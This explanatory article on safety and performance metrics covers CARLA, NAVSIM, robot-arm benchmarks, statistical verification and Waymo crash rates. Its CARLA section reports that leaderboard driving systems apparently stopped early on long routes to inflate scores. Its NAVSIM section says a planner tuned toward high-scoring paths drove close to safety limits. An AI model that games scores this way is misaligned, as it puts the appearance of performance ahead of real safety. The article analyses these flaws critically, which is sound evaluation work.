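The best stopping distance, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on the length of the route, so the problem is worst on long routes. On this 10 km route, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. A car falls below that level if it hits another vehicle more than about once every 5 km. Bench2Drive, another benchmark that runs in CARLA, has routes of about 150 m, so stopping early would raise the score only if I were below about 0.001.

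The leaderboard's other rules didn't prevent the strategy. The simulator ends a route when a car has been inactive for 180 seconds, but the car keeps its score up to that point. A penalty for driving too slowly applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that parks after 11.5% never incurs it.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their driving network on 20 long routes, with and without an instruction to stop after about 1.5 km:

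| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by about five in one case and more than three in the other, without any improvement in the driving. The calculation behind the stopping point is approximate. The paper's results table lists values of I between 0.04 and 0.18 for this network, which would put the best stopping point well under a kilometre. The formula also predicts a far lower score for the full route than the measured 0.96, probably because infractions vary between routes and a few good routes raise the average.

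Stopping early appears to have been a common strategy. None of the good leaderboard submissions that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1% of the route on average. They infer that all of these cars stopped early, either deliberately or in effect.

### CARLA's new formula

CARLA's developers changed the penalty in March 2025, because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as

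P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j)

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is their weight. The new weights keep the penalty for a single infraction almost unchanged:

| One infraction on a full route | Factor in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 | 62.5 |
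| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose the weighted infractions accumulate at a steady rate of a per kilometre. The score and its derivative are then

S(x) = 100x / (1 + aLx)

S′(x) = 100 / (1 + aLx)²

The derivative is always positive, so the score keeps rising to the end of the route. If all the infractions in the earlier example were collisions with vehicles, I = 0.43 would mean about 1.65 collisions per kilometre. Under the new formula, this car scores 4.9 if it stops after 11.5% of the route and 7.7 if it finishes.

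Such a poor driver has little incentive to finish. It already has 7.2 points at the halfway mark, and the second half of the route adds only about half a point. The result also depends on a steady rate of infractions. A car that has completed 90% of the route cleanly has 90 points, but if it then hits a pedestrian before the finish, it ends with 50. A car that could foresee the collision would score more by stopping, which would also be the right thing to do.

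Removing the exponential penalty made repeated collisions much cheaper. These are the scores for a full route with nothing else wrong:

| Pedestrians hit | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

In version 2.1, the tenth collision lowers the score by less than one point, about as much as leaving out the last 1% of a clean route. Both versions also give 50 points to a complete route with one pedestrian collision and to half a route with no infractions. Few people would consider those drives equally good. The formula is adequate for ranking software in a simulator, but a score of 50 is little help in judging whether a car is safe.

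Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies the completed percentage by I to give 100 · x · I. This score depends on the number of infractions per kilometre, not the total the car has accumulated. It rises steadily with distance but still falls exponentially as collisions become more frequent.

### NAVSIM's exchange rate

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic. The driving software sees a scene through the car's sensors and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then follows that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Each scene's score is

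NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

The formula combines a product, two gates and a weighted average:

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at any moment and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with that of a rule-based planner, on a scale from 0 to 1.
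- C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a careful planner makes 80% progress in every scene and is perfect in every other respect. It scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.917. A bold planner makes full progress but causes a collision with a road user in a share q of scenes. It scores 0 in those scenes and 1 in the rest, so its average is 1 − q. The bold planner ranks higher if it crashes in fewer than one in twelve scenes (8.3%). Twelve scenes last 48 seconds in total, but the benchmark selects difficult scenes, so this isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. If every collision were with a static object, the threshold would double to 16.7%.

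Published results show the same trade-off between safety and progress. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) lists a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with an average collision score of 94.6, a progress score of 99.9 and an overall score of 89.1. DiffusionDrive, a learned planner, has a better collision score (98.2) but makes less progress (82.2). Its overall score is 88.1, lower than PDM-Closed's, even though PDM-Closed lost three times as many points for collisions.

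Different kinds of driving can also produce the same score. A car that is already at rest and stays there without incident gets 7/12, or 0.583. So does a car that makes full progress but comes dangerously close to another vehicle. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a single score too coarse for training their planner, so they also gave the planner the separate parts of the score.

*NAVSIM* defends its weights by reporting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their ranks when progress, time to collision and comfort were weighted equally. Equal weights would lower the break-even crash rate in the example from 8.3% to 6.7%. The ranking check is useful, but it covers only three entries and leaves the two gates unchanged.

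The published averages can't reproduce the overall score either. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages across scenes, because the benchmark calculates a score for each scene first. Vault, the planner in *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026), has an actual score of 94.6, but putting its average sub-scores into the formula gives 93.3. The actual score is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and the formula can only take away a scene's points once. The 1.3-point difference is much larger than Vault's 0.1-point lead over the next-best planner in its comparison.

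### What version 2 changed

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of NAVSIM. It adds gates for driving in the wrong direction and for ignoring traffic lights, and includes lane keeping and a second comfort measure in the weighted average. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it out, the average becomes

(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

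where LK is lane keeping and EC is the extra comfort measure. A planner with 80% progress and no other faults now scores 15/16, or 0.938. The bold planner falls behind it once it crashes in more than 6.25% of scenes, down from 8.3%. Adding comfort and lane-keeping terms therefore made collisions more expensive relative to progress, because progress became a smaller part of the average.

The new version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalizing a car for briefly crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this exemption may also hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

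The test now also includes other vehicles that react to the car, and a second stage that examines how well the car recovers from small deviations. Before the test, the researchers generate artificial camera views from positions near the end of the human driver's path. The software plans again from each view, and the views closest to where its first path ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with full simulation results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Multiplying the stages' scores worked better than averaging them, so a product can summarize consecutive stretches of driving better than an average.

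On version 2's harder scenes, cautious planners did better. In a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, SimScale scored 53.2 and RAP scored 39.6, although RAP made more progress in both stages. SimScale's collision score in the second stage was 94.5, compared with 83.2 for RAP, and it stayed on the road more often. RAP's lead of 11 to 14 points in progress added only about 4 points to its weighted average. The weights are the same for easy and hard scenes, but planners' failures differ more on hard scenes.

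Small changes to the scoring software can also change scores by more than the real differences between planners. Xing and colleagues scored the planner Vault at 88.3 with the original version 2 evaluator and 91.2 with a corrected one, which treats the human driver's violations differently. Cao and colleagues therefore discourage researchers from publishing unofficial scores, and note that even updating a standard numerical library can affect the results.

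### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving?

NAVSIM's first version scores one four-second plan at a time, while a real car has to live with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared planners' published NAVSIM scores with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, where the car drives complete short routes among traffic that reacts to it. They found eight planners with results on both benchmarks and calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order:

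| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

The overall score predicted the ranking better than any of its parts did. It also did far better than an older measure, the distance between a planned path and a human driver's, which showed no significant correlation in a separate set of seven planners.

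The low correlation for collisions doesn't mean that avoiding them is unimportant, because all eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little room for differences to show. With so few planners, one can also change the result considerably. Leaving out SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, raises the correlation to about 0.67. Repeated Bench2Drive tests of the same planner can differ by about five points, so some of the ranks may be due to chance.

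SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which ranked below SafeDrive on NAVSIM but above it on Bench2Drive, had made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM. Most of the driving scores also come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct points for it.

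A simpler score, NC × DAC × EP, predicted the ranking just as well as the full formula. So did DAC × EP, which contains no collision measure. A composite score can therefore predict another while leaving out collisions, the outcome that matters most for safety. Both benchmarks also reward progress, which accounts for part of their agreement. The study shows that NAVSIM is a useful guide to Bench2Drive results and takes little compute, but it does not show that either benchmark predicts crashes on real roads.

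### Ranking, tuning and selection

There are still good reasons to use a single number. A competition has to rank its entries, and NAVSIM's 2024 challenge had 463 from 143 teams. An automated search for better controller settings has to determine whether each change is an improvement. Many planners also have to choose one path while driving, and a set of undominated paths would still leave them with that choice. Vault, for example, generates 1,024 possible paths for each scene and picks one by predicting each path's official score.

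The number becomes less reliable once engineers optimise for it. During training, Vault collected paths with perfect NAVSIM scores and learned to produce similar ones. Its progress score rose to 92.9, compared with 87.5 for human drivers, and in two of the published examples it overtook a car that the human kept following. Vault's overall score of 94.6 is almost the same as the human score of 94.8. Yet the humans in these scenes had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and Vault did not. Its extra progress adds about two points, which offsets much of what it loses for those failures.

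Li and colleagues explain that such planners tend to drive close to their limits because more progress earns more points until the car crosses a safety threshold. The highest-scoring paths therefore often lie right beside that threshold, where a small error can reduce an excellent score to zero. When they directed an early version of their planner toward higher-scoring paths, its overall results got worse. They improved the planner by replacing two pass-or-fail safety labels with measurements of how close the car is to a violation at every moment of the path.

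A single number can combine safety and performance without fixing their relative weights in advance if the sub-scores are kept separate. Wang and colleagues recommend that leaderboards display the sub-scores prominently, and the original *NAVSIM* paper acknowledges that its benchmark may eventually need to evaluate several objectives at once. Kirby and colleagues' planner, DrivoR, predicts six sub-scores for every candidate path and combines them only when choosing a path. An operator who wants a more cautious car can increase the weight on safety without retraining the network.

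## How many runs are needed, and how often are both goals met?

The joint success rate is the share of runs that meet both the safety requirement and the performance requirement. Testers can calculate it from records of individual runs, but not from separate averages for safety and performance. More runs make the result more reliable, and confirming that safety violations are rare usually takes far more runs than measuring performance.

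### What two averages reveal

Suppose that 80 of 100 runs are safe and 80 perform well. The number that do both depends on whether the failures fall in the same runs:

| Failures of safety and performance | Both goals met | Safe only | Performs well only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Are unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Always coincide | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

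In general, if a share a of runs is safe and a share b performs well, the joint success rate J lies in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

J can't exceed the smaller share, because a run that meets both goals counts towards each. A share 1 − a of runs is unsafe and a share 1 − b performs badly, so if no run fails on both, J is at its lower bound of a + b − 1. Multiplying a by b gives J only if the two kinds of failure are independent. They often aren't, since a strong disturbance can worsen both scores and a cautious controller can improve safety at the expense of performance.

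The bounds on the joint rate differ by the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. If 98% of runs perform well, the safety rate therefore determines the joint rate to within two percentage points.

The same bounds apply to shares of time. For four of the cruise control networks that Xie and colleagues tested with and without their safety monitor, the separate safety and performance scores put the share of time that met both conditions in the following ranges:

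| Network | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DNN1 | 42.1–51.1% | 61.2–63.6% |
| DNN2 | 34.7–53.1% | 66.6–69.2% |
| TD3 | 79.6–85.4% | 88.5–92.4% |
| SAC | 86.9–93.0% | 89.9–94.4% |

DNN1's performance score fell when the monitor was on, but the share of time it spent both safe and at speed rose by at least 10 percentage points. The fallback controller alone was both safe and at speed 62.2–64.8% of the time, about the same as DNN1 with the monitor.

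SAC's safety and performance scores both rose, but the time that met both conditions could still have fallen because the two ranges only partly overlap. In the fuel system, the performance limits lie within the safety limits, so the share of time that met both equals the performance share, which fell for both networks.

A joint share of time is still not a joint success rate, because short lapses could spoil every run.

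### Safe success in robotics

Researchers who test robot arms have begun to directly count runs that meet both the safety and performance goals. Many of these arms use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual success rate records only whether the object ended up in the right place. In an example from *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is leaning on the can. If the robot just takes the can, the bottle falls over and the run still counts as a success. The safe success rate counts only successful runs in which the robot broke no safety limit.

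*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. It reported collision avoidance and task completion separately. With the paper's safety filter, 68.9% of runs were free of collisions and 67.5% completed the task, so between 36.4% and 67.5% met both goals. Without the filter, the rates were 17.1% and 57.8%, so at most 17.1% met both. The filter therefore increased the share of runs that met both goals, but by an unknown amount. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also lists collision avoidance and task success as separate metrics.

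*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot's network inside a learned video simulation, reports the joint rate on SafeLIBERO and on a real arm. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, created 200 household tasks with safety rules that are independent of the goal. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety checks to two existing benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. They report the rate of unsafe successes, and subtracting it from the ordinary success rate gives safe success. These are some of the results:

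| Tasks | Learned controller | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in hazards (Luo) | average of four | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |
| Built-in hazards (Luo) | Cosmos3 | 52.2% | 15.1% | 71% |
| Household (Peng) | π0.5, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 29.8% | 6% |
| LIBERO | MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.4% | 18% |
| RoboCasa-365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 46% |
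| SafeLIBERO, nearby obstacles | OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| SafeLIBERO, nearby obstacles | SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |
| Five tasks on real robots | SafeDojo | 76% | 70% | 8% |

The last column can be misleading on its own. When *SafeDojo* applied Hu and colleagues' filter to a different network, only 12% of the successes were unsafe, the lowest share of any method in the comparison. But the filtered network completed only 32.4% of the tasks, so its safe success rate of 28.5% was also the lowest.

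A safety rate on its own can also mislead. Peng and colleagues found that networks that hadn't been trained on their tasks were safe in 78–83% of runs but succeeded in less than 2%. In at least half of those safe runs, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task. After training, π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0.5's safe success rate was three percentage points higher.

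Comparing the joint rate with the product of the two averages shows how safety and success are related. Luo and colleagues divided their tasks by when the hazard matters:

| Hazard | Success | No violation | Product | Actual safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 30.5% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 32.1% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| Left behind at the end | 35.2% | 47.9% | 16.9% | 5.6% |
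| All tasks | 33.7% | 30.3% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

Over all tasks, safety and success look unrelated, because the rate of achieving both is close to the product of their individual rates. The separate rows show two opposite relationships that cancel out. Robots that succeeded were more likely to have moved safely, but success also made an unsafe ending more likely, because an arm has to put an object down to leave it balanced on the edge of a shelf.

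Luo and colleagues also tried describing the hazard in the instruction and telling the robot how to avoid it. With these instructions, the robots mostly just completed fewer tasks. Unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of runs, but safe successes also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%.

Safe success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, because they depend on the safety rules. Fan and colleagues set limits such as 200 newtons for contact forces and 5 mm for moving a bystander object, and found violations in 47–59% of runs on RoboCasa-365. *SafeManip* (2026) applied different rules to tasks from the same benchmark and found violations in 29–42% of runs, though the two studies did not test all the same networks. Some rules may not suit the task. When Fan and colleagues tested moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every network broke a limit, so the safe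 success rate was zero. The limit may need changing as much as the networks do. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses its own tasks and also finds a clear gap between completing a task and strictly following the safety rules.

### How much 100 clean runs prove

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 3%, 100 clean runs in a row would happen 4.8% of the time. A tester who sees 100 clean runs can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, but can't rule out 2%. Setting the chance to 5% gives the general upper limit:

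p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the violation:

| To show a rate below | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even one violation raises the number of runs needed. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,700 runs if one violation occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

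Performance is much easier to measure. The uncertainty of an average is its standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the 95% margin after 100 runs is

1.96 × σ / √100 ≈ 0.2σ

If a car's mean speed error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, 100 runs give its average to within 0.1 m/s. Every run adds information about the size of the error, whereas a run without a violation only adds one to the count of such runs. The margin is less reliable if a few runs have very large errors, because a sample of 100 may not include any of them.

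Song and colleagues' 100 random inputs per model were therefore enough to compare average errors, but a controller that met its hard safety requirement in all 100 runs could still violate it in nearly 3% of runs with similar random inputs. The 100% safety probabilities that Wagner and colleagues report mean little without the number of test runs. Estimating how often both goals are met takes more runs than comparing average errors, but fewer than ruling out rare safety failures. If 80 of 100 runs meet both goals, the 95% range for the joint success rate is about 71% to 87%.

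These calculations assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of interest. Luo and colleagues ran each robot 30 times on each task under each type of instruction, but these were ten repeats in each of only three fixed scenes. Thirty runs without a failure would therefore be good evidence about those scenes but much weaker evidence about a new one.

### Training the same controller twice

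Training a network involves chance, for example in its starting weights or the actions it tries. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so the same algorithm produces a different controller when the seed changes. Thousands of test runs on one controller can measure that controller precisely, but they do not show what the algorithm usually produces.

Fan and colleagues tried to make the network π0.5 safer using 607 pairs of successful runs. The two runs in each pair began from the same state, but one was safe and the other unsafe, and they trained the network to prefer the safe one. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested each new version from the same 200 starting positions. The original network was safe in 85.0% of runs. The new versions averaged 90.8%, and the best reached 94.5%. Reporting only the best seed would have put the improvement at 9.5 percentage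 points instead of 5.8.

The variance of an average safety rate has one part from training and one from testing. With S trained controllers and n test runs of each, it is approximately

σ_train² / S + p(1 − p) / (S n)

More test runs on the same controllers reduce the error from limited testing, but not the error from differences between controllers. Suppose controllers trained with different seeds average 90% safety, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Testing three controllers with 200 runs each gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten times as many runs on the same three controllers reduce it only to 1.8, while spreading the original 600 runs over 12 controllers reduces it to 1.5. Many studies stop at three or five seeds because training often takes more time and computation than testing.

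"Seed" can also refer to other sources of chance. Luo and colleagues used three seeds to set the layout of the scene, and Peng and colleagues used three to control randomness in the network's choice of movements. Changing these seeds doesn't involve retraining the network, so the spread in results across them leaves out the variation that Fan and colleagues found.

### Comparing controllers on identical inputs

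Some test inputs are harder than others. If two controllers face different inputs, one may score better because it got the easier ones. Giving both the same inputs removes this source of error and can greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

Suppose that an old controller meets both goals in 80 of 100 runs and a new one does so in 88. If the inputs were different, the 95% margin on the eight-point difference is about ±10 points, so there may be no real improvement. If the inputs were identical, the tester can set aside those on which the two controllers had the same result and look at the rest:

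| Inputs on which only the new controller succeeds | Inputs on which only the old one succeeds | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 12 | about 22% |

Both rows have the same totals of 80 and 88, but only the first is good evidence of an improvement. This calculation is McNemar's test. Readers can apply it only if researchers publish results for each input, because the totals don't show on which inputs the controllers differed.

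For a continuous score such as tracking error, the tester subtracts one controller's error from the other's on each input and averages the differences. If both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and a correlation of 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.22 m/s. Without pairing, the same precision would take ten times as many runs.

Fan and colleagues tested most of their networks from the same starting states, but five of the nine on RoboCasa-365 had a different set. They warn that comparisons between the two groups are therefore unpaired. Small differences should be interpreted carefully even when runs are paired. On SafeLIBERO's second level, *SafeDojo* reports a safe success rate of 49.62%, compared with 49.50% for the strongest rival method. With the benchmark's standard 800 runs per level, that is a difference of one run.

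### Simulating rare events

Ordinary simulation spends most of its time on uneventful runs. Importance sampling makes hazardous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If a set of conditions x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, each violation under those conditions counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated rate = (1/N) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs with a violation)

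In a simple example, the lead car brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and the controller violates its safety requirement in a fifth of those runs and in no others. The true violation rate is 1 in 5,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would most likely contain no violations. The tester instead makes the lead car brake hard in half of the runs and gives each violation a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the rate, and getting the same precision from ordinary runs would take over half a million of them.

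The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If hard braking is ten times as common as assumed, the true rate is ten times as high. The method also works badly if violations occur where the tester didn't expect them. One violation without hard braking would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate, ten times the original figure.

Splitting is an alternative that doesn't require the tester to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It breaks a rare event into more common steps. For cruise control, the steps might be a margin below 15 m, then 10 m, 5 m and 0 m. The tester saves the state of every run that reaches the first level, starts new runs from those states, and repeats this at each level. If a tenth of the runs reach the first level, and a tenth of the runs started from each level reach the next, the violation rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand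 runs per level, or 4,000 in total, are enough to estimate each step, but 4,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no violation. Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restart a run, some randomness after each restart, and a margin that shrinks gradually. It helps little if the danger comes from a sudden sensor failure while the gap is still large.

### Statistical verification

Statistical verification turns the count of clean runs into a formal guarantee. The tester chooses a tolerable failure probability ε and an acceptable risk δ of wrongly approving a controller that exceeds it. If N randomly drawn scenarios all pass, where

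N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, N is again 2,995. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the plant, so the method can work where a mathematical proof is out of reach.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes this check part of training. The algorithm improves a network by trying random changes to its weights on a limited set of scenarios, then tests the result on new ones. If a scenario causes a failure, the algorithm adds it to the training set and resumes training. It stops when the check finds no failures.

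Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, write the resulting certificate as a statement about both goals:

Pr(return < β, or a safety constraint broken) ≤ ε

β is a minimum return that training is designed to raise. The certificate implies that at least a share 1 − ε of scenarios meet both the safety and performance requirements. Separate certificates for the two requirements, each with failure probability ε, would guarantee this for only a share 1 − 2ε.

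For a simulated humanoid robot, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci certified a minimum return of 12,240 and report that the robot never falls. Such a certificate still allows falls in a share ε of scenarios, but this weaker guarantee can cover more situations. In the later work with Cao and Caccamo, the region of starting states that passed the statistical check was about 6 times as large as the mathematically certified one for balancing a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

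The more controllers a tester checks, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. If δ is 5% and the tester checks 20 controllers that each fail slightly too often, the chance that at least one passes could be 64%. Using a smaller δ for each check corrects for this and requires only modestly more runs, because N grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The guarantee also covers only the simulator and the distribution of scenarios used for the check. Peng and colleagues tested three networks in matched simulated and real scenes, with 30 runs in each of 12 settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, since a violation rate of 20% from 30 runs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The measurements also differed, because a human operator judged violations on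 the real robot while software judged them in simulation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a simulated violation rate predicts the real one.

### What an adversarial search can show

A single violation found by falsification proves that the system can fail, and engineers can replay the run to find out why. Unlike random testing, though, falsification doesn't measure how often the system fails. Song and colleagues' search made the conventional reactor controller fail in 30 of 30 attempts, but that 100% is the success rate of the search, and the same controller had done well on random inputs. In a real plant, the harmful input might arise every day or never.

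Results from Xie and colleagues show that estimating a failure rate from a guided search can make it too high. On their DDPG reactor network, purely random inputs led to a violation in all 30 attempts, after an average of 23.8 simulations. Because those inputs were independent, the network must fail on about one random input in 24, or 4%. A version of their search that also tried inputs near promising ones needed only 13.3 simulations on average, so the same calculation would give 7.5% for the same network. Even the 4% applies to inputs drawn at random from the permitted range, which may differ from those a working reactor receives.

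An unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate either. Each new input depends on earlier results, so 300 simulations in a search are not 300 independent tests, and the rule of three doesn't apply. Most of the simulations may have been in one harmless region. Engineers can still use a search to prepare for importance sampling. They use it to find dangerous conditions, test those conditions more often than they occur in use, and weight the results to correct for the difference. To calculate the weights, they need measurements of how often those conditions occur in use.

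## How are the two measured in driverless cars and insulin pumps?

Once a controller is in everyday use, nobody can rerun the same day with a different one, so safety analysts compare driverless cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. Companies publish figures on the quality of the service separately, if at all. Doctors score both the safety and the performance of an insulin pump from a single recording of the patient's glucose.

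### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
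| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the full distance, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 predicted by the benchmark. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

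The crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. An injury to anyone inside or outside the Waymo counts, regardless of fault. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, to be consistent with police records, which don't count such vehicles among those that crashed. The rate therefore omits a crash in which a stopped Waymo makes another driver swerve into a third car.

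Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and excludes freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same record as either of them.
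3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes.
4. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive equally in both. Their average is 4, but the benchmark for a robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown is 5.

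The correction for unreported crashes raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without such a correction, so the overall finding does not depend on the correction.

The choice of location matters more. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco (0.67 against 6.71) and 65% below it in Los Angeles (0.86 against 2.49). Most of this difference comes from the benchmarks, since Waymo's own rates were similar in the two cities. The combined reduction of 82% therefore depends partly on how Waymo divides its driving between cities.

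*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. The comparison still does not adjust for some differences between Waymo and human driving. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, interviewed in Fortune for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), also cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists in the same form.

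An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, because the IIHS study includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

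### Rides and refusals

A robotaxi's job is to take people where they want to go, and miles driven measure this only roughly. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, written for a San Diego climate campaign, Hatlestad (2026) reports that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months carried no passenger. If half of its miles everywhere were empty, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles driven with a passenger, 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile.

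That calculation is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also drive without passengers between fares. Waymo acknowledges that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, but points out that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that the airbag crash rate fell by as much as the injury rate. Both units are useful, because the rate per vehicle mile measures the danger a Waymo brings to a street, and the rate per passenger mile measures the danger per unit of useful transport.

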